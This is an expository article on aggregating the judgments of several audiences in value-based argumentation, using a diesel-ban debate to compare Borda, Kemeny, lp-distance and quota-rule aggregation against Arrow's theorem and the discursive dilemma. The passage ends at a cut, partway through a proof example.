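# Combining the judgments of several audiences over a shared argumentation framework

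## Arguments, values and audiences, and the three places to combine them

Abstract argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence and logic that models a debate as a network, with arguments as nodes and attacks between them as arrows. Value-based argumentation adds that each argument promotes some value, such as fairness or health, and that people rank these values differently. One person may therefore find an attack decisive when another does not, so two people who have heard the same debate can reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. If they must give a joint answer, they need a method for combining their views. The candidate methods, and the theorems that limit them, come largely from social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many opinions into one.

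### Argumentation frameworks

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the field's basic model. An argumentation framework is a pair (Ar, →), where Ar is a set of arguments and a → b means that a attacks b. The model leaves out the inner structure of arguments and represents only the attacks between them.

The running example is a debate over banning diesel cars to clean the air in big cities, adapted from *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019). It has six arguments, and the abbreviations name the value each one promotes.

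- A: Cities should ban diesel cars. (environmental responsibility, ER)
- B: Artisans, who deserve protection, cannot afford new cars. (social fairness, SF)
- C: The state can subsidise electric cars for artisans. (SF)
- E: The state can build charging stations. (infrastructure efficiency, IE)
- F: There is no money for any extra costs. (economic viability, EV)
- G: Health matters more than the economy, so the state should spend whatever fighting pollution takes. (ER)

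The attacks are B → A, C → B, F → C, F → E, F → G and G → F. The original has a seventh argument, D, that electric cars need too many new charging stations, and E is the reply to it. Without D, E attacks nothing, and whether E is accepted depends on F.

Dung starts from two notions to determine which arguments a reasonable person can accept together. A set of arguments is conflict-free when no member attacks itself or another member. {A, B} is not conflict-free because B attacks A. A set S defends an argument a when, for every b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b. For example, {C} defends A because C attacks B, the only attacker of A. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. {A, C} is not admissible because F attacks C and no member of the set attacks F. Adding G, which attacks F, makes the set admissible.

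A complete extension is an admissible set that also contains every argument it defends. {A, C, G} falls short of this because it defends E as well, and adding E makes it complete. Dung singles out some extensions for special attention:

- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. To build it, start with the arguments that have no attackers, add whatever these defend, and repeat until nothing new comes in.
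- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

In the diesel debate every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {B, F} and {A, C, E, G}, and both are stable. The choice between them depends on whether F or G wins, which nothing in the framework can settle. *Value-based Argumentation* describes this as the usual result of a dilemma, with the grounded semantics accepting neither side and the preferred semantics allowing either but giving no reason to choose.

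The same ideas can be expressed as labellings, which suit voting better. A labelling marks every argument *in*, *out* or *undecided*. In a complete labelling, an argument is *in* exactly when all its attackers are *out*, and *out* exactly when some attacker is *in*. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, define the other semantics as kinds of complete labelling. With respect to set inclusion, the grounded labelling has the smallest set of *in* arguments and a preferred labelling has a maximal one. A stable labelling leaves no argument *undecided*. The extension corresponding to a labelling is the set of arguments it marks *in*. The diesel framework has three complete labellings, one for each of its two preferred extensions and one in which all six arguments are *undecided*.

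### Values and audiences

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon added values to handle disagreements about what to do, where neither side can prove the other wrong. He drew on Chaïm Perelman, a theorist of rhetoric who held that an argument always addresses an audience with its own values. Bench-Capon's example is a dispute over taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides agree that each policy would have its promised effect and that both effects are good, but they disagree about which matters more.

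A value-based argumentation framework is accordingly a tuple (Ar, →, V, val), where V is a set of values and the function val assigns one of them to each argument. An audience is a ranking ≻ of the values. Bench-Capon lets an audience leave some values uncompared, but Lisowski and colleagues require a strict ranking of all of them, and so will the example. Argument a defeats argument b for an audience when

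a → b, and it is not the case that val(b) ≻ val(a).

An attack fails only if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so an attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds. If we keep all the arguments and delete the attacks that fail, we get the audience's defeat graph. This graph is an ordinary argumentation framework, so all of Dung's definitions apply to it.

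Values also remove the dilemmas, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Every cycle then contains at least two values, so somewhere in it an argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, so the defeat graph has no cycles. Dung had already proved that a framework without infinite chains of attackers, which for a finite framework means one without cycles, has exactly one complete extension, and that this extension is also grounded, preferred and stable. So under Bench-Capon's condition an audience with a strict ranking always has one definite answer, whichever semantics is used. The diesel debate meets the condition because its only cycle runs between F and G, whose values differ.

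*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives a labelling procedure with two rules for finding the answer. The procedure labels an argument "in" if all its attackers are "out" or it has no attackers, and "out" if at least one attacker is "in". It repeats these rules until every argument has a label.

### Three experts on one debate

The panel has three members, with the rankings that Lisowski and colleagues gave them:

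- Expert 1: EV ≻ IE ≻ SF ≻ ER
- Expert 2: EV ≻ ER ≻ SF ≻ IE
- Expert 3: SF ≻ ER ≻ EV ≻ IE

Checking each attack against each ranking gives the three defeat graphs.

| Attack | Values | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | SF against ER | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| C → B | SF against SF | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| F → C | EV against SF | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
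| F → E | EV against IE | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| F → G | EV against ER | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| G → F | ER against EV | fails | fails | succeeds |

For Expert 1, the attack on F fails, so F is in. F defeats C, E and G, so they are out. With C out, B has no remaining defeater, so B is in, and B defeats A. Her grounded extension is {B, F}. She accepts that there is no money, accepts the artisans' complaint, and rejects the ban.

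Expert 2 also puts the economy first, and the procedure runs the same way as far as B. But she ranks the environment above fairness, so B's attack on A fails and A is in her extension, {A, B, F}. She agrees that artisans cannot afford new cars and that nobody can help them, but she still wants the ban. Her extension is conflict-free in her defeat graph, but it would not be in the original framework, where B attacks A.

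For Expert 3, the attack on G fails, so G is in and F is out. With F out, C and E are in. C defeats B, so B is out and A is in. The extension is {A, C, E, G}, which means spending the money, subsidising the artisans and banning the cars.

| | A | B | C | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | out | in | out | out | in | out |
| Expert 2 | in | in | out | out | in | out |
| Expert 3 | in | out | in | in | out | in |

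Two of the three experts accept the ban.

The panel might have avoided voting by looking for points on which all audiences agree. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is acceptable to every possible audience, and subjectively acceptable if it is acceptable to at least one. Some real disputes yield objectively acceptable arguments. In a case that Bench-Capon takes from the literature on law and ethics, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, enters Carla's house and uses hers. The first argument is that saving a life justifies taking the insulin. A second attacks it because the taking infringes Carla's property rights, and a third attacks the second because compensation would put this right. The second and third arguments both promote property, so the third defeats the second for every audience, and the first is acceptable whether life or property ranks higher.

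The diesel debate offers no such luck. The extensions of Experts 1 and 3 have no argument in common, so nothing is objectively acceptable. The ban comes close, as it turns out. A is out only for an audience that ranks EV above SF and SF above ER, and just 4 of the 24 possible rankings do so. Expert 1 happens to hold one of the four. (With many values such a survey becomes hopeless in general: k values have k! rankings, and Kim and colleagues point out that checking them all is impractical even for k = 10.)

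All this assumes that the panel shares the arguments, the attacks and the assignment of values to arguments, and differs only over the ranking. Lisowski and colleagues concede that this is a real restriction. In the diesel debate, the outcome can depend on how the panel classes F, the claim that there is no money. Bench-Capon treats fact as an extra value that every audience ranks first, and F could easily pass for a fact about the budget. If the panel classed it that way, F would defeat C and G for all three experts, and B would be in for all three. The ban would then survive only for Expert 2, who ranks the environment above fairness, so the majority for the ban would become a majority against it even though nobody had changed a ranking.

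### Where the combining can happen

Each expert's reasoning runs in two steps, from a value ordering to a defeat graph and from the defeat graph to a labelling. The group can step in at any of the three stages. Write D(≻) for the defeat graph that an ordering produces, and L(D) for the labelling that a defeat graph produces. A group of n members can then compute

- L(D(f(≻₁, …, ≻ₙ))), by merging the orderings with a rule f and deriving everything else from the merged ordering;
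- L(g(D₁, …, Dₙ)), by merging the defeat graphs with a rule g and labelling the result;
- h(L₁, …, Lₙ), by merging the finished labellings with a rule h.

The functions f, g and h are aggregation rules, and the list of submissions each takes as input is a profile. The routes can lead to the same result. *Collective argumentation*, a survey of the field, gives an example with three arguments in which two agents accept {a, c} and one accepts {a, b}, and majority votes on the attacks and on the arguments both lead to {a, c}. The routes can also lead to different results, even in a debate as small as the one about diesel.

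The stages differ in how much information the members must give the rule. An ordering carries the most. In the diesel debate, no attack sets infrastructure against fairness or the environment, so a defeat graph does not record those comparisons. Expert 2 could swap her last two values without changing her defeat graph. The 24 orderings produce only 12 different defeat graphs, and these produce only 7 different labellings, since every audience that ranks ER above EV ends up with {A, C, E, G}, regardless of the rest of its ordering.

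Researchers disagree about whether the lost information matters. The survey reports that Coste-Marquis and colleagues, who pioneered the merging of argumentation frameworks, call voting on the accepted arguments naive because it discards the attacks that led each member to accept them. Delobelle and colleagues disagree when several expert groups report on one topic, because each group delivers a set of arguments to accept and the structure of its internal debate is not central. There are also practical reasons to ask people for less information. Lisowski and colleagues note that experts may not want to disclose their values but may be quite willing to say which attacks they regard as successful. Some people may also have no full ranking to disclose. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, follow the philosopher John Searle in holding that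 preference orderings are more often a product of practical reasoning than an input to it.

### What a fair rule should satisfy

Social choice theorists judge aggregation rules by axioms, and the same few recur at all three stages. An item is what the audiences vote on, which can be a pair of values ("does EV rank above SF?"), an attack, or an argument.

- Unanimity: where all members agree, the group follows them. Lisowski and colleagues apply this item by item, so that an attack which succeeds for every member must succeed for the group. Awad and colleagues ask for less under the same name, namely that the group return a labelling L when every member submits exactly L.
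- Anonymity: it makes no difference who submitted what. If two experts exchange their ballots, the result stays the same.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose submission is the group's result in every profile. On a panel of two or more, any anonymous rule satisfies this.
- Neutrality: the rule has no favourites among the items. Two items that draw the same votes from the same members get the same verdict.
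- Independence: the verdict on an item depends only on the members' verdicts on that item. The group's view of B → A may depend on the fact that Experts 1 and 3 count it as a success and Expert 2 does not, but it may not shift because somebody has changed their mind about F → G.
- Monotonicity: if some members switch to the verdict that the group has already reached on an item, the group keeps that verdict.

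Two more requirements are universal domain and collective rationality. Universal domain means that the rule gives a result for every profile of admissible submissions. Collective rationality means that the result meets the same standard as the submissions, so if the submissions are orderings, the result must be an ordering, and if they are complete labellings, it must be a complete labelling.

Independence is the axiom most open to doubt here. Arguments are connected by attacks, so it is odd to require that the decision about argument A not depend on argument B. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the axiom, partly because it plays a role in the study of strategic voting and partly because judgment aggregation, the neighbouring field whose method they follow, usually assumes it.

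### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result about such axioms is the economist Kenneth Arrow's, from 1951. In the version for strict orderings that Lisowski and colleagues use, a rule is a dictatorship if it accepts every profile of strict orderings over at least three alternatives, always returns a strict ordering, and satisfies unanimity and independence. The entry *Arrow's Theorem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the result as a list of modest demands that no procedure can meet together, except in the very simplest cases. For instance, majority voting meets them all when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters.

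Majority voting on pairs of values can fail to produce an ordering. Suppose one member ranks EV ≻ SF ≻ ER, another SF ≻ ER ≻ EV and a third ER ≻ EV ≻ SF. Two of them put EV above SF, two put SF above ER, and two put ER above EV, so the group's preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, and Arrow showed that no more sophisticated rule that treats each pair independently can avoid the problem.

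A common proof uses coalitions that can force their view of a pair of values on the group even when everyone else disagrees. The whole panel is such a coalition by unanimity. Independence and the required transitivity of the result then yield two lemmas. First, a coalition that can force its view on one pair can do so on every pair. Second, any such coalition with two or more members contains a smaller one with the same power. Applying the second lemma repeatedly leaves a single person with that power. The diesel debate has four values, so the theorem applies to any panel that merges its orderings.

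### The discursive dilemma

Arrow's theorem is about rankings. Combining verdicts on connected claims raises a separate difficulty, which legal scholars noticed first. For example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Doctrine: (p and q) ↔ r | Liable (r) |
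|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The majority holds that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, that these two together make the defendant liable, and that the defendant is not liable. If the court votes on the issues and derives the verdict from them, the defendant loses, and the court has reasons that support its ruling, but two of the three judges think the ruling is wrong. If the court votes directly on the verdict, the defendant wins, as those two judges think is right, but the court has no coherent opinion to publish.

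Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the idea from Kornhauser and Sager, who described it as the doctrinal paradox, to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who gave it the more general name of discursive dilemma. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explain that the problem became tractable for theorists once the doctrine was treated as one more proposition to vote on, which turned the paradox into a logical inconsistency. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, then proved that no systematic procedure that treats the judges alike, majority voting or otherwise, can solve such problems in general. A procedure is systematic if it decides each proposition only from the votes on that proposition (independence) and uses the same formula for every proposition (neutrality). A sequel with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), compares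 this with Arrow's result, which does not carry over straightforwardly to judgments on connected propositions.

Lisowski and colleagues see the same tension between merging orderings and merging defeat graphs. It extends to labellings, where the members vote directly on the conclusions, and it could arise in the diesel panel. Experts 2 and 3 form the majority for the ban, but each rejects the step that the other's conclusion depends on. Expert 2 thinks the subsidies are unaffordable but holds that the environment outweighs the artisans' complaint. Expert 3 ranks fairness above the environment, so the complaint would rule out the ban if subsidies did not answer it.

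## Combining the value orderings

The three experts disagree only about how to rank the four values, so a natural way to reach a joint answer is to combine their rankings first. A preference aggregation rule turns the three rankings into one, which the panel adopts as its own audience. The panel then determines which attacks succeed and which arguments are accepted, just as a single person with that ranking would.

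### The Borda rule and the diesel ban

Lisowski and colleagues use Borda's rule as their example. On each ballot a value earns one point for every value ranked below it, so the four values earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The rule then orders the values by their totals.

| | EV | SF | ER | IE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

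The collective ordering is EV ≻ SF ≻ ER ≻ IE. Under this ordering, G's attack on F fails and the other five attacks succeed. The same holds under Expert 1's ranking, so the group has the same defeat graph and reaches the same conclusions, {B, F}, even though she ranks infrastructure second and the group ranks it last. The group therefore rejects the ban, which Experts 2 and 3 both accept.

To see why, recall that A is out only for an audience that ranks EV above SF and SF above ER.

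| | EV above SF | SF above ER | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | rejected |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | accepted |
| Expert 3 | no | yes | accepted |
| Majority | yes | yes | accepted |

Each half of the condition has majority support, but only Expert 1 belongs to both majorities. This is the doctrinal paradox again, with comparisons of values in place of legal issues. A panel that merges its orderings is like the court that votes on the issues and derives the verdict from them. The panel has a coherent case against the ban (there is no money for subsidies, and fairness to artisans outweighs clean air), but two of its three members think the conclusion is wrong.

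Borda can reject an option that every panel member accepts. Suppose one member ranks the values EV ≻ ER ≻ SF ≻ IE and the other ranks them SF ≻ EV ≻ ER ≻ IE. The first accepts the ban because the environment outweighs the artisans' complaint. The second accepts it because fairness outweighs the budget, so the subsidies can go ahead and answer the complaint. The totals are EV 5, SF 4, ER 3 and IE 0, which again gives EV ≻ SF ≻ ER ≻ IE, and the ban fails. The unanimity axiom doesn't prevent this, because it protects agreement about pairs of values, and the group ordering respects every such agreement here. How badly this counts against the method depends on whether agreement for incompatible reasons deserves protection. A panel that must publish its reasons might accept the result, but one that only wanted to decide whether to ban diesel cars would probably find it absurd.

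### Majority cycles, and what Borda and Kemeny do with them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet as two eighteenth-century pioneers of the subject. Condorcet's method takes a majority vote on each pair of values. In the diesel panel, EV beats SF and ER by two votes to one and IE by three to none, SF beats ER and IE by two to one, and ER beats IE by two to one. This is the same ordering that Borda's method gives, so the ban would still fail.

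Pairwise majority no longer produces an ordering if Expert 2 makes one small change and ranks the environment above the economy, so that her ranking becomes ER ≻ EV ≻ SF ≻ IE. Experts 1 and 2 still rank EV above SF, and Experts 1 and 3 still rank SF above ER, but Experts 2 and 3 now rank ER above EV. These three values form a Condorcet cycle, and infrastructure loses to all of them. No audience can hold cyclic preferences, so the panel has no majority ordering to apply to the attacks.

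The Borda totals are EV 6, SF 5, ER 5 and IE 2. The economy (EV) comes first, but fairness (SF) and the environment (ER) tie, and the ban depends on which of them the group ranks higher. The panel accepts {A, B, F}, which includes the ban, if ER ranks above SF, but only {B, F} if SF ranks above ER. Lisowski and colleagues require a fixed tie-breaking order, and the one they use in an example favours ER. Under that order the panel accepts the ban, although the order was not chosen with diesel cars in mind.

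Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, picks the ordering that contradicts the members' pairwise comparisons the fewest times. Three experts ranking four values make 18 comparisons in all. On the original panel, EV ≻ SF ≻ ER ≻ IE contradicts five of them, and every other ordering contradicts more. After Expert 2's change of mind, three orderings tie with six contradictions each:

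- EV ≻ SF ≻ ER ≻ IE, which rejects the ban;
- SF ≻ ER ≻ EV ≻ IE, which accepts it;
- ER ≻ EV ≻ SF ≻ IE, which also accepts it.

Ties like these arise partly because the panel is small. With more voters, the two rules usually give definite answers, but the answers may differ. Suppose eleven members all put infrastructure last. Five rank the other values EV ≻ SF ≻ ER, four rank them SF ≻ ER ≻ EV, and two rank them ER ≻ EV ≻ SF. The majorities again form a cycle: 7 to 4 for EV over SF, 9 to 2 for SF over ER, and 6 to 5 for ER over EV. Kemeny's rule drops the narrowest majority and returns EV ≻ SF ≻ ER, so the ban fails. Borda's rule, applied to these three values, gives SF 13 points, EV 12 and ER 8. With fairness ranked first, F's attack on C fails, C defeats B, and the group accepts {A, C, F}. The group therefore bans the cars and supports the subsidies even though it agrees there is no money,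 because it ranks fairness higher.

I know of no neutral way to choose between the two here.

Kemeny's rule stays closer to the majority verdicts, while Borda also considers how many places separate two values on a ballot. Kemeny's ordering is harder to compute (NP-hard in general), but with four values there are only 24 orderings to check.

### What Arrow's theorem costs here

Arrow used the term "social welfare function" for a rule that turns individual orderings into a collective one. Pu, Luo and colleagues (2013) brought the idea into this field in *Social Welfare Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, which Lisowski and colleagues cite as an earlier proposal for aggregating preferences in value-based argumentation. Arrow's theorem applies to any such proposal when there are three or more values, so the proposal must give up at least one of his conditions.

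Borda and Kemeny, with ties broken by a fixed order, both violate independence. On the cyclic panel, Borda puts EV above ER by 6 points to 5, although two of the three experts prefer ER. The extra point comes from infrastructure, which all three experts rank below EV but only two rank below ER. If Expert 1 moved infrastructure to the bottom of her ranking, EV, SF and ER would tie at 6 points. Her opinion of infrastructure therefore affects whether the economy outranks the environment, yet the only argument that promotes infrastructure is E, which attacks nothing and has no bearing on the ban.

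A defender of Borda can reply that this is useful information. Expert 1 ranks the environment below even infrastructure, which suggests that she cares little about it, and that information is lost under a rule that treats each pair in isolation. But positions in a ranking also depend on which values are on the list. Whoever drew up the framework could widen the gap between two values by adding minor ones that some members would place between them.

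Another option is to give up universal domain. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be lined up so that each voter likes them less the further they lie from her favourite on either side. With three values, this requires that at least one of them be nobody's last choice. The original diesel panel does not meet this condition, because among EV, SF and ER, Expert 1 ranks ER last, Expert 2 ranks SF last and Expert 3 ranks EV last. Its majorities formed an ordering anyway, but this was not guaranteed.

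### Values with numerical weights

An ordering cannot express that someone finds fairness slightly more important than the environment, or vastly more. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, work with graded preferences instead. For every pair of values, member i gives a number Pᵢ[j, k] between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means indifference and 0.75 means a clear preference for j over k. Their value systems also contain judgements, on a scale from −1 to 1, of how well each action serves each value. The method merges the judgements and the preferences separately but in the same way. For the preferences, it looks for the collective grades P that minimise

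( Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ,ₖ |Pᵢ[j, k] − P[j, k]|ᵖ )^(1/p),

where wᵢ is the influence of member i and p ≥ 1 is a parameter that the designer chooses. This is the ℓp distance between the group's grades and the members'.

The parameter p controls how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, the method minimises the sum of the disagreements, which for a single grade means taking the median, so a dissenter's exact position hardly matters. At p = 2, it takes the weighted mean. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement counts, and the result lies halfway between the two most extreme members. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the p = 1 solution utilitarian and the limiting solution egalitarian, because the latter makes the worst-off member as well off as possible.

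Suppose the diesel experts grade their preference for fairness over the environment at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. These grades fit their rankings, with Expert 2 strongly favoring the environment.

| | Group's grade for SF over ER | Sum of disagreements | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| p = 2 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| p = ∞ | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

At p = 1 the group ranks fairness higher, as the majority does, but at p = 2 Expert 2's strong preference is already enough to reverse that ranking. If the economy remains the highest-ranked value, B's attack on A then fails and the ban passes. Choosing p is therefore a substantive decision about whose objections count, even though it looks technical.

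Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on 34 countries from the European Values Study, using two values they call religiosity and permissiveness. A country's grade for religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important. When every country had equal weight, the collective grade rose from 0.504 at p = 1 to 0.580 at p = ∞. The grade at p = ∞ is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and the Czech Republic, at 0.22, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it. When the researchers weighted countries by population, the grade at p = 1 fell to 0.444, so permissiveness ranked higher. At p = ∞ it remained 0.580, because the weights drop out of the formula. They present this as an illustration of the method rather than a finding about Europe, which seems right because the survey answers only roughly represent a ranking of values.

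Condorcet's problem could not arise in the study, which used only two values, but it can arise when the method is applied to three or more. If members submit only the grades 0 and 1, the median is the majority verdict on each pair, and the cyclic diesel panel produces the same cycle as before. At p = ∞, every pair on which the members disagree gets 0.5, so the group has no preference on those pairs. One remedy is to give each value a single numerical weight instead of grading the pairs, because weights always put the values in order, apart from ties.

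### Several agreements instead of one

A compromise between two camps may suit neither, so *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets a population split into groups, each with its own agreement. A member's value system consists of a weight for each value, with the weights adding up to 1, and a matrix that rates each option by each value. Members also have confidence bounds for how far they are willing to move on the weights and on the ratings.

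The more weight a member gives a value, the more utility she loses when the group's weight or rating differs from hers by a given amount. If her own weight for value j is ωᵢⱼ, a group weight of ωⱼ lowers her utility by ((ωⱼ − ωᵢⱼ)/(1 − ωᵢⱼ))², and the formula for ratings has the same form. In an example about ways to travel, two friends both rate the private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Shifting the rating by one point lowers the first friend's utility by 6.25 and the second's by about 2.

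The algorithm needs no central server. It starts by linking members whose value systems lie within both parties' bounds, and then repeats three steps:

1. Each member moves some way towards the current positions of the members she has links to.
2. In the same update, she also moves in the direction that raises her own utility, by a step that shrinks over time. If the result falls outside the permitted range, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest permitted point.
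3. The algorithm revises the links, dropping those between members who are now too far apart and adding new ones between members who have come close enough.

The network eventually settles into separate clusters. If the members of a cluster stay sufficiently connected, they converge on the value system that maximises the sum of their utilities.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two datasets. The first comes from a 2020 consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, where residents assessed six energy policies. It contains value systems for 876 participants, which earlier researchers had estimated from the participants' choices and stated motivations. The second covers 36 countries from the European Values Study. The number of groups depends heavily on the bounds, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set at quartiles of the distances between members.

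| Confidence bound | Groups among 876 residents | Groups among 36 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | not run |

The researchers prefer the median bound for the Dutch data because 45 groups, many with a single member, are hard to interpret. The eight groups have quite different preferences. One ranks becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country first among the six policies, and another ranks it last. The countries form two groups, a more religious one made up mainly of Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, and a more permissive one made up mainly of Western European countries.

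The study compares these agreements with single agreements from the ℓp method. On the Dutch data, the utilitarian version left some residents with very low utility. The egalitarian version kept everyone's utility for the ratings between −12.33 and −8, where 0 is the best possible score, but most residents did better under the decentralized method. Some of this advantage is built in, because smaller groups of like-minded people will always find agreements closer to their own views, and a population split into 876 groups of one would score perfectly. The gain in utility therefore cannot show how many groups there ought to be. The bounds also came from the data, and nobody asked the residents how far they would move. These bounds are supposed to limit how far an agreement may depart from a member's original value system, but the rule for links compares the members' current positions with one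 another, so a long series of small concessions could carry someone further than she was willing to go.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) reach a similar picture of society by a different method in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. They infer a small set of group value systems from people's choices between pairs of options, and look for groups that represent their members well and differ clearly from one another. They apply the method to data on train journeys.

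Having several agreements is useful when a government can vary its policy by place, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different policies for different areas. It is less useful to the diesel panel, which must either recommend the ban or not.

### An ordering behind every result, and its price

For a panel that needs one answer, the main advantage of merging the orderings is that the result can always be justified. If the panel's rule returns an ordering, that ordering explains why each attack succeeds or fails in the collective defeat graph. *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, 2018) illustrates why explanations matter with a parent who calls off a bike trip and owes her child a reason. A city that rejects a diesel ban also owes its residents a reason. Under the Borda ordering, it can say that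 it ranks the economy above fairness and fairness above the environment, and anyone can check that the rejection follows.

Each member must disclose a full strict ranking of the values, including comparisons that no attack in the debate depends on. These extra comparisons can change the outcome. Lisowski and colleagues leave rankings with ties for future work, so a member who cares equally about fairness and the environment has to invent a preference between them. Members may also misstate their rankings to get the conclusion they want.

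The members must also agree on which value each argument promotes, and reclassifying A can change the outcome, just as reclassifying F did. If the panel classifies the ban as promoting economic viability, on the grounds that it will cut the cost of treating lung disease, B's attack on it fails under the same Borda ordering and the ban goes through.

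## Voting on which attacks succeed

A panel can also combine its members' views without asking them to rank the values. Each expert submits her defeat graph, which serves as a yes-or-no vote on whether each attack succeeds. The panel counts the votes, keeps the attacks that get enough of them, and labels the resulting graph as if it belonged to a single person.

### The voting rules and the diesel ban

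A quota rule with quota q keeps an attack if at least q members count it as a success. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, Chen and Endriss call the two extremes the nomination rule (q = 1) and the unanimity rule (q = n, where n is the number of members). Majority rule lies between them. On a panel of even size, a weak majority needs only half the votes, while a strict majority needs more than half. Although the nomination rule is extreme, Chen and Endriss see some appeal in it because the group takes seriously any conflict that even one member raises.

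Other rules treat members unequally. An oligarchic rule keeps exactly those attacks that every member of a fixed coalition supports. If the coalition has only one member, the rule is a dictatorship and returns that member's graph. A member has a veto if no attack can pass without her support. Every coalition member has a veto under an oligarchic rule, and everyone has one under the unanimity rule, but no other quota rule gives anyone a veto. A qualified majority rule combines majority voting with vetoes by requiring a majority that includes certain named members.

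The choice of rule decides the fate of the diesel ban.

| Rule | Attacks that pass | Accepted arguments | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | all six | {B, F} or {A, C, E, G} | unsettled |
| Majority | B → A, C → B, F → C, F → E, F → G | {B, F} | rejected |
| Unanimity | C → B, F → E | {A, C, F, G} | accepted |
| Majority with a veto for Expert 2 | C → B, F → C, F → E, F → G | {A, B, F} | accepted |
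| Majority with a veto for Expert 3 | B → A, C → B, F → E | {A, C, F, G} | accepted |

The majority graph is Expert 1's graph, so the group rejects a ban that two of its three members accept. Borda's ordering produced the same graph, though Lisowski and colleagues warn that the two methods need not agree. They give different results on the cyclic panel, where Expert 2 ranks the environment above the economy. The values had no majority ordering on this panel, but a clear majority still decides whether each attack succeeds. G now defeats F, and the group accepts {A, C, E, G}, even though no single ranking of the values produces the majority graph.

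Under nomination, the panel gets back the framework it started with, including the standoff between F and G that the experts' values had resolved. Under unanimity, neither attack passes, because the experts disagree about whether F defeats G or G defeats F. The group then accepts both that there is no money and that the state should spend whatever it takes, which no expert believes. The unanimity rule deletes an attack whenever one person objects, so if both attacks in a conflict draw objections, the conflict disappears.

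### What it means to preserve an agreement

Members who disagree about attacks may still agree on a broader property, for instance that a certain argument is acceptable or that the graph has no cycles. Chen and Endriss study when voting preserves such agreement. A rule preserves a property if the group's graph has it whenever every member's graph does. This is collective rationality applied to one property at a time. For acceptability, they require the rule to preserve "x is acceptable" for every argument x, since a guarantee for only one argument would be of little use.

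The quota rules are the only rules that satisfy six axioms: anonymity, neutrality, independence, monotonicity, unanimity and groundedness. Groundedness means that the group cannot accept an attack that nobody supports, and is unrelated to the grounded extension. Dietrich and List proved this characterization of the quota rules for judgment aggregation, and Endriss and Grandi (2016) extended the result to graphs in general.

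Conflict-freeness is the easiest property to preserve. If a set is conflict-free in every member's graph, no member supports an attack inside it, so a grounded rule cannot introduce one. This guarantee covers only sets that are conflict-free for every member, so it did not prevent the unanimity rule from accepting F and G together.

An admissible set must also defend its members. When there are at least four arguments, the nomination rule is the only quota rule that preserves admissibility. To see why nomination works, suppose a set S is admissible for everyone and some argument b attacks a member of S in the group's graph. Then at least one person supports that attack. In her graph, S defends itself, so some argument in S attacks b. Under nomination, her support alone puts this counterattack in the group's graph too.

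Every quota q of 2 or more fails, as the following profile shows. There are four arguments, a, b, c and d, and n members, who vote as follows.

| | d → a | b → d | c → d |
|---|---|---|---|
| q − 1 members | yes | yes | no |
| 1 member | yes | no | yes |
| The other n − q members | no | no | no |
| Total votes | q | q − 1 | 1 |

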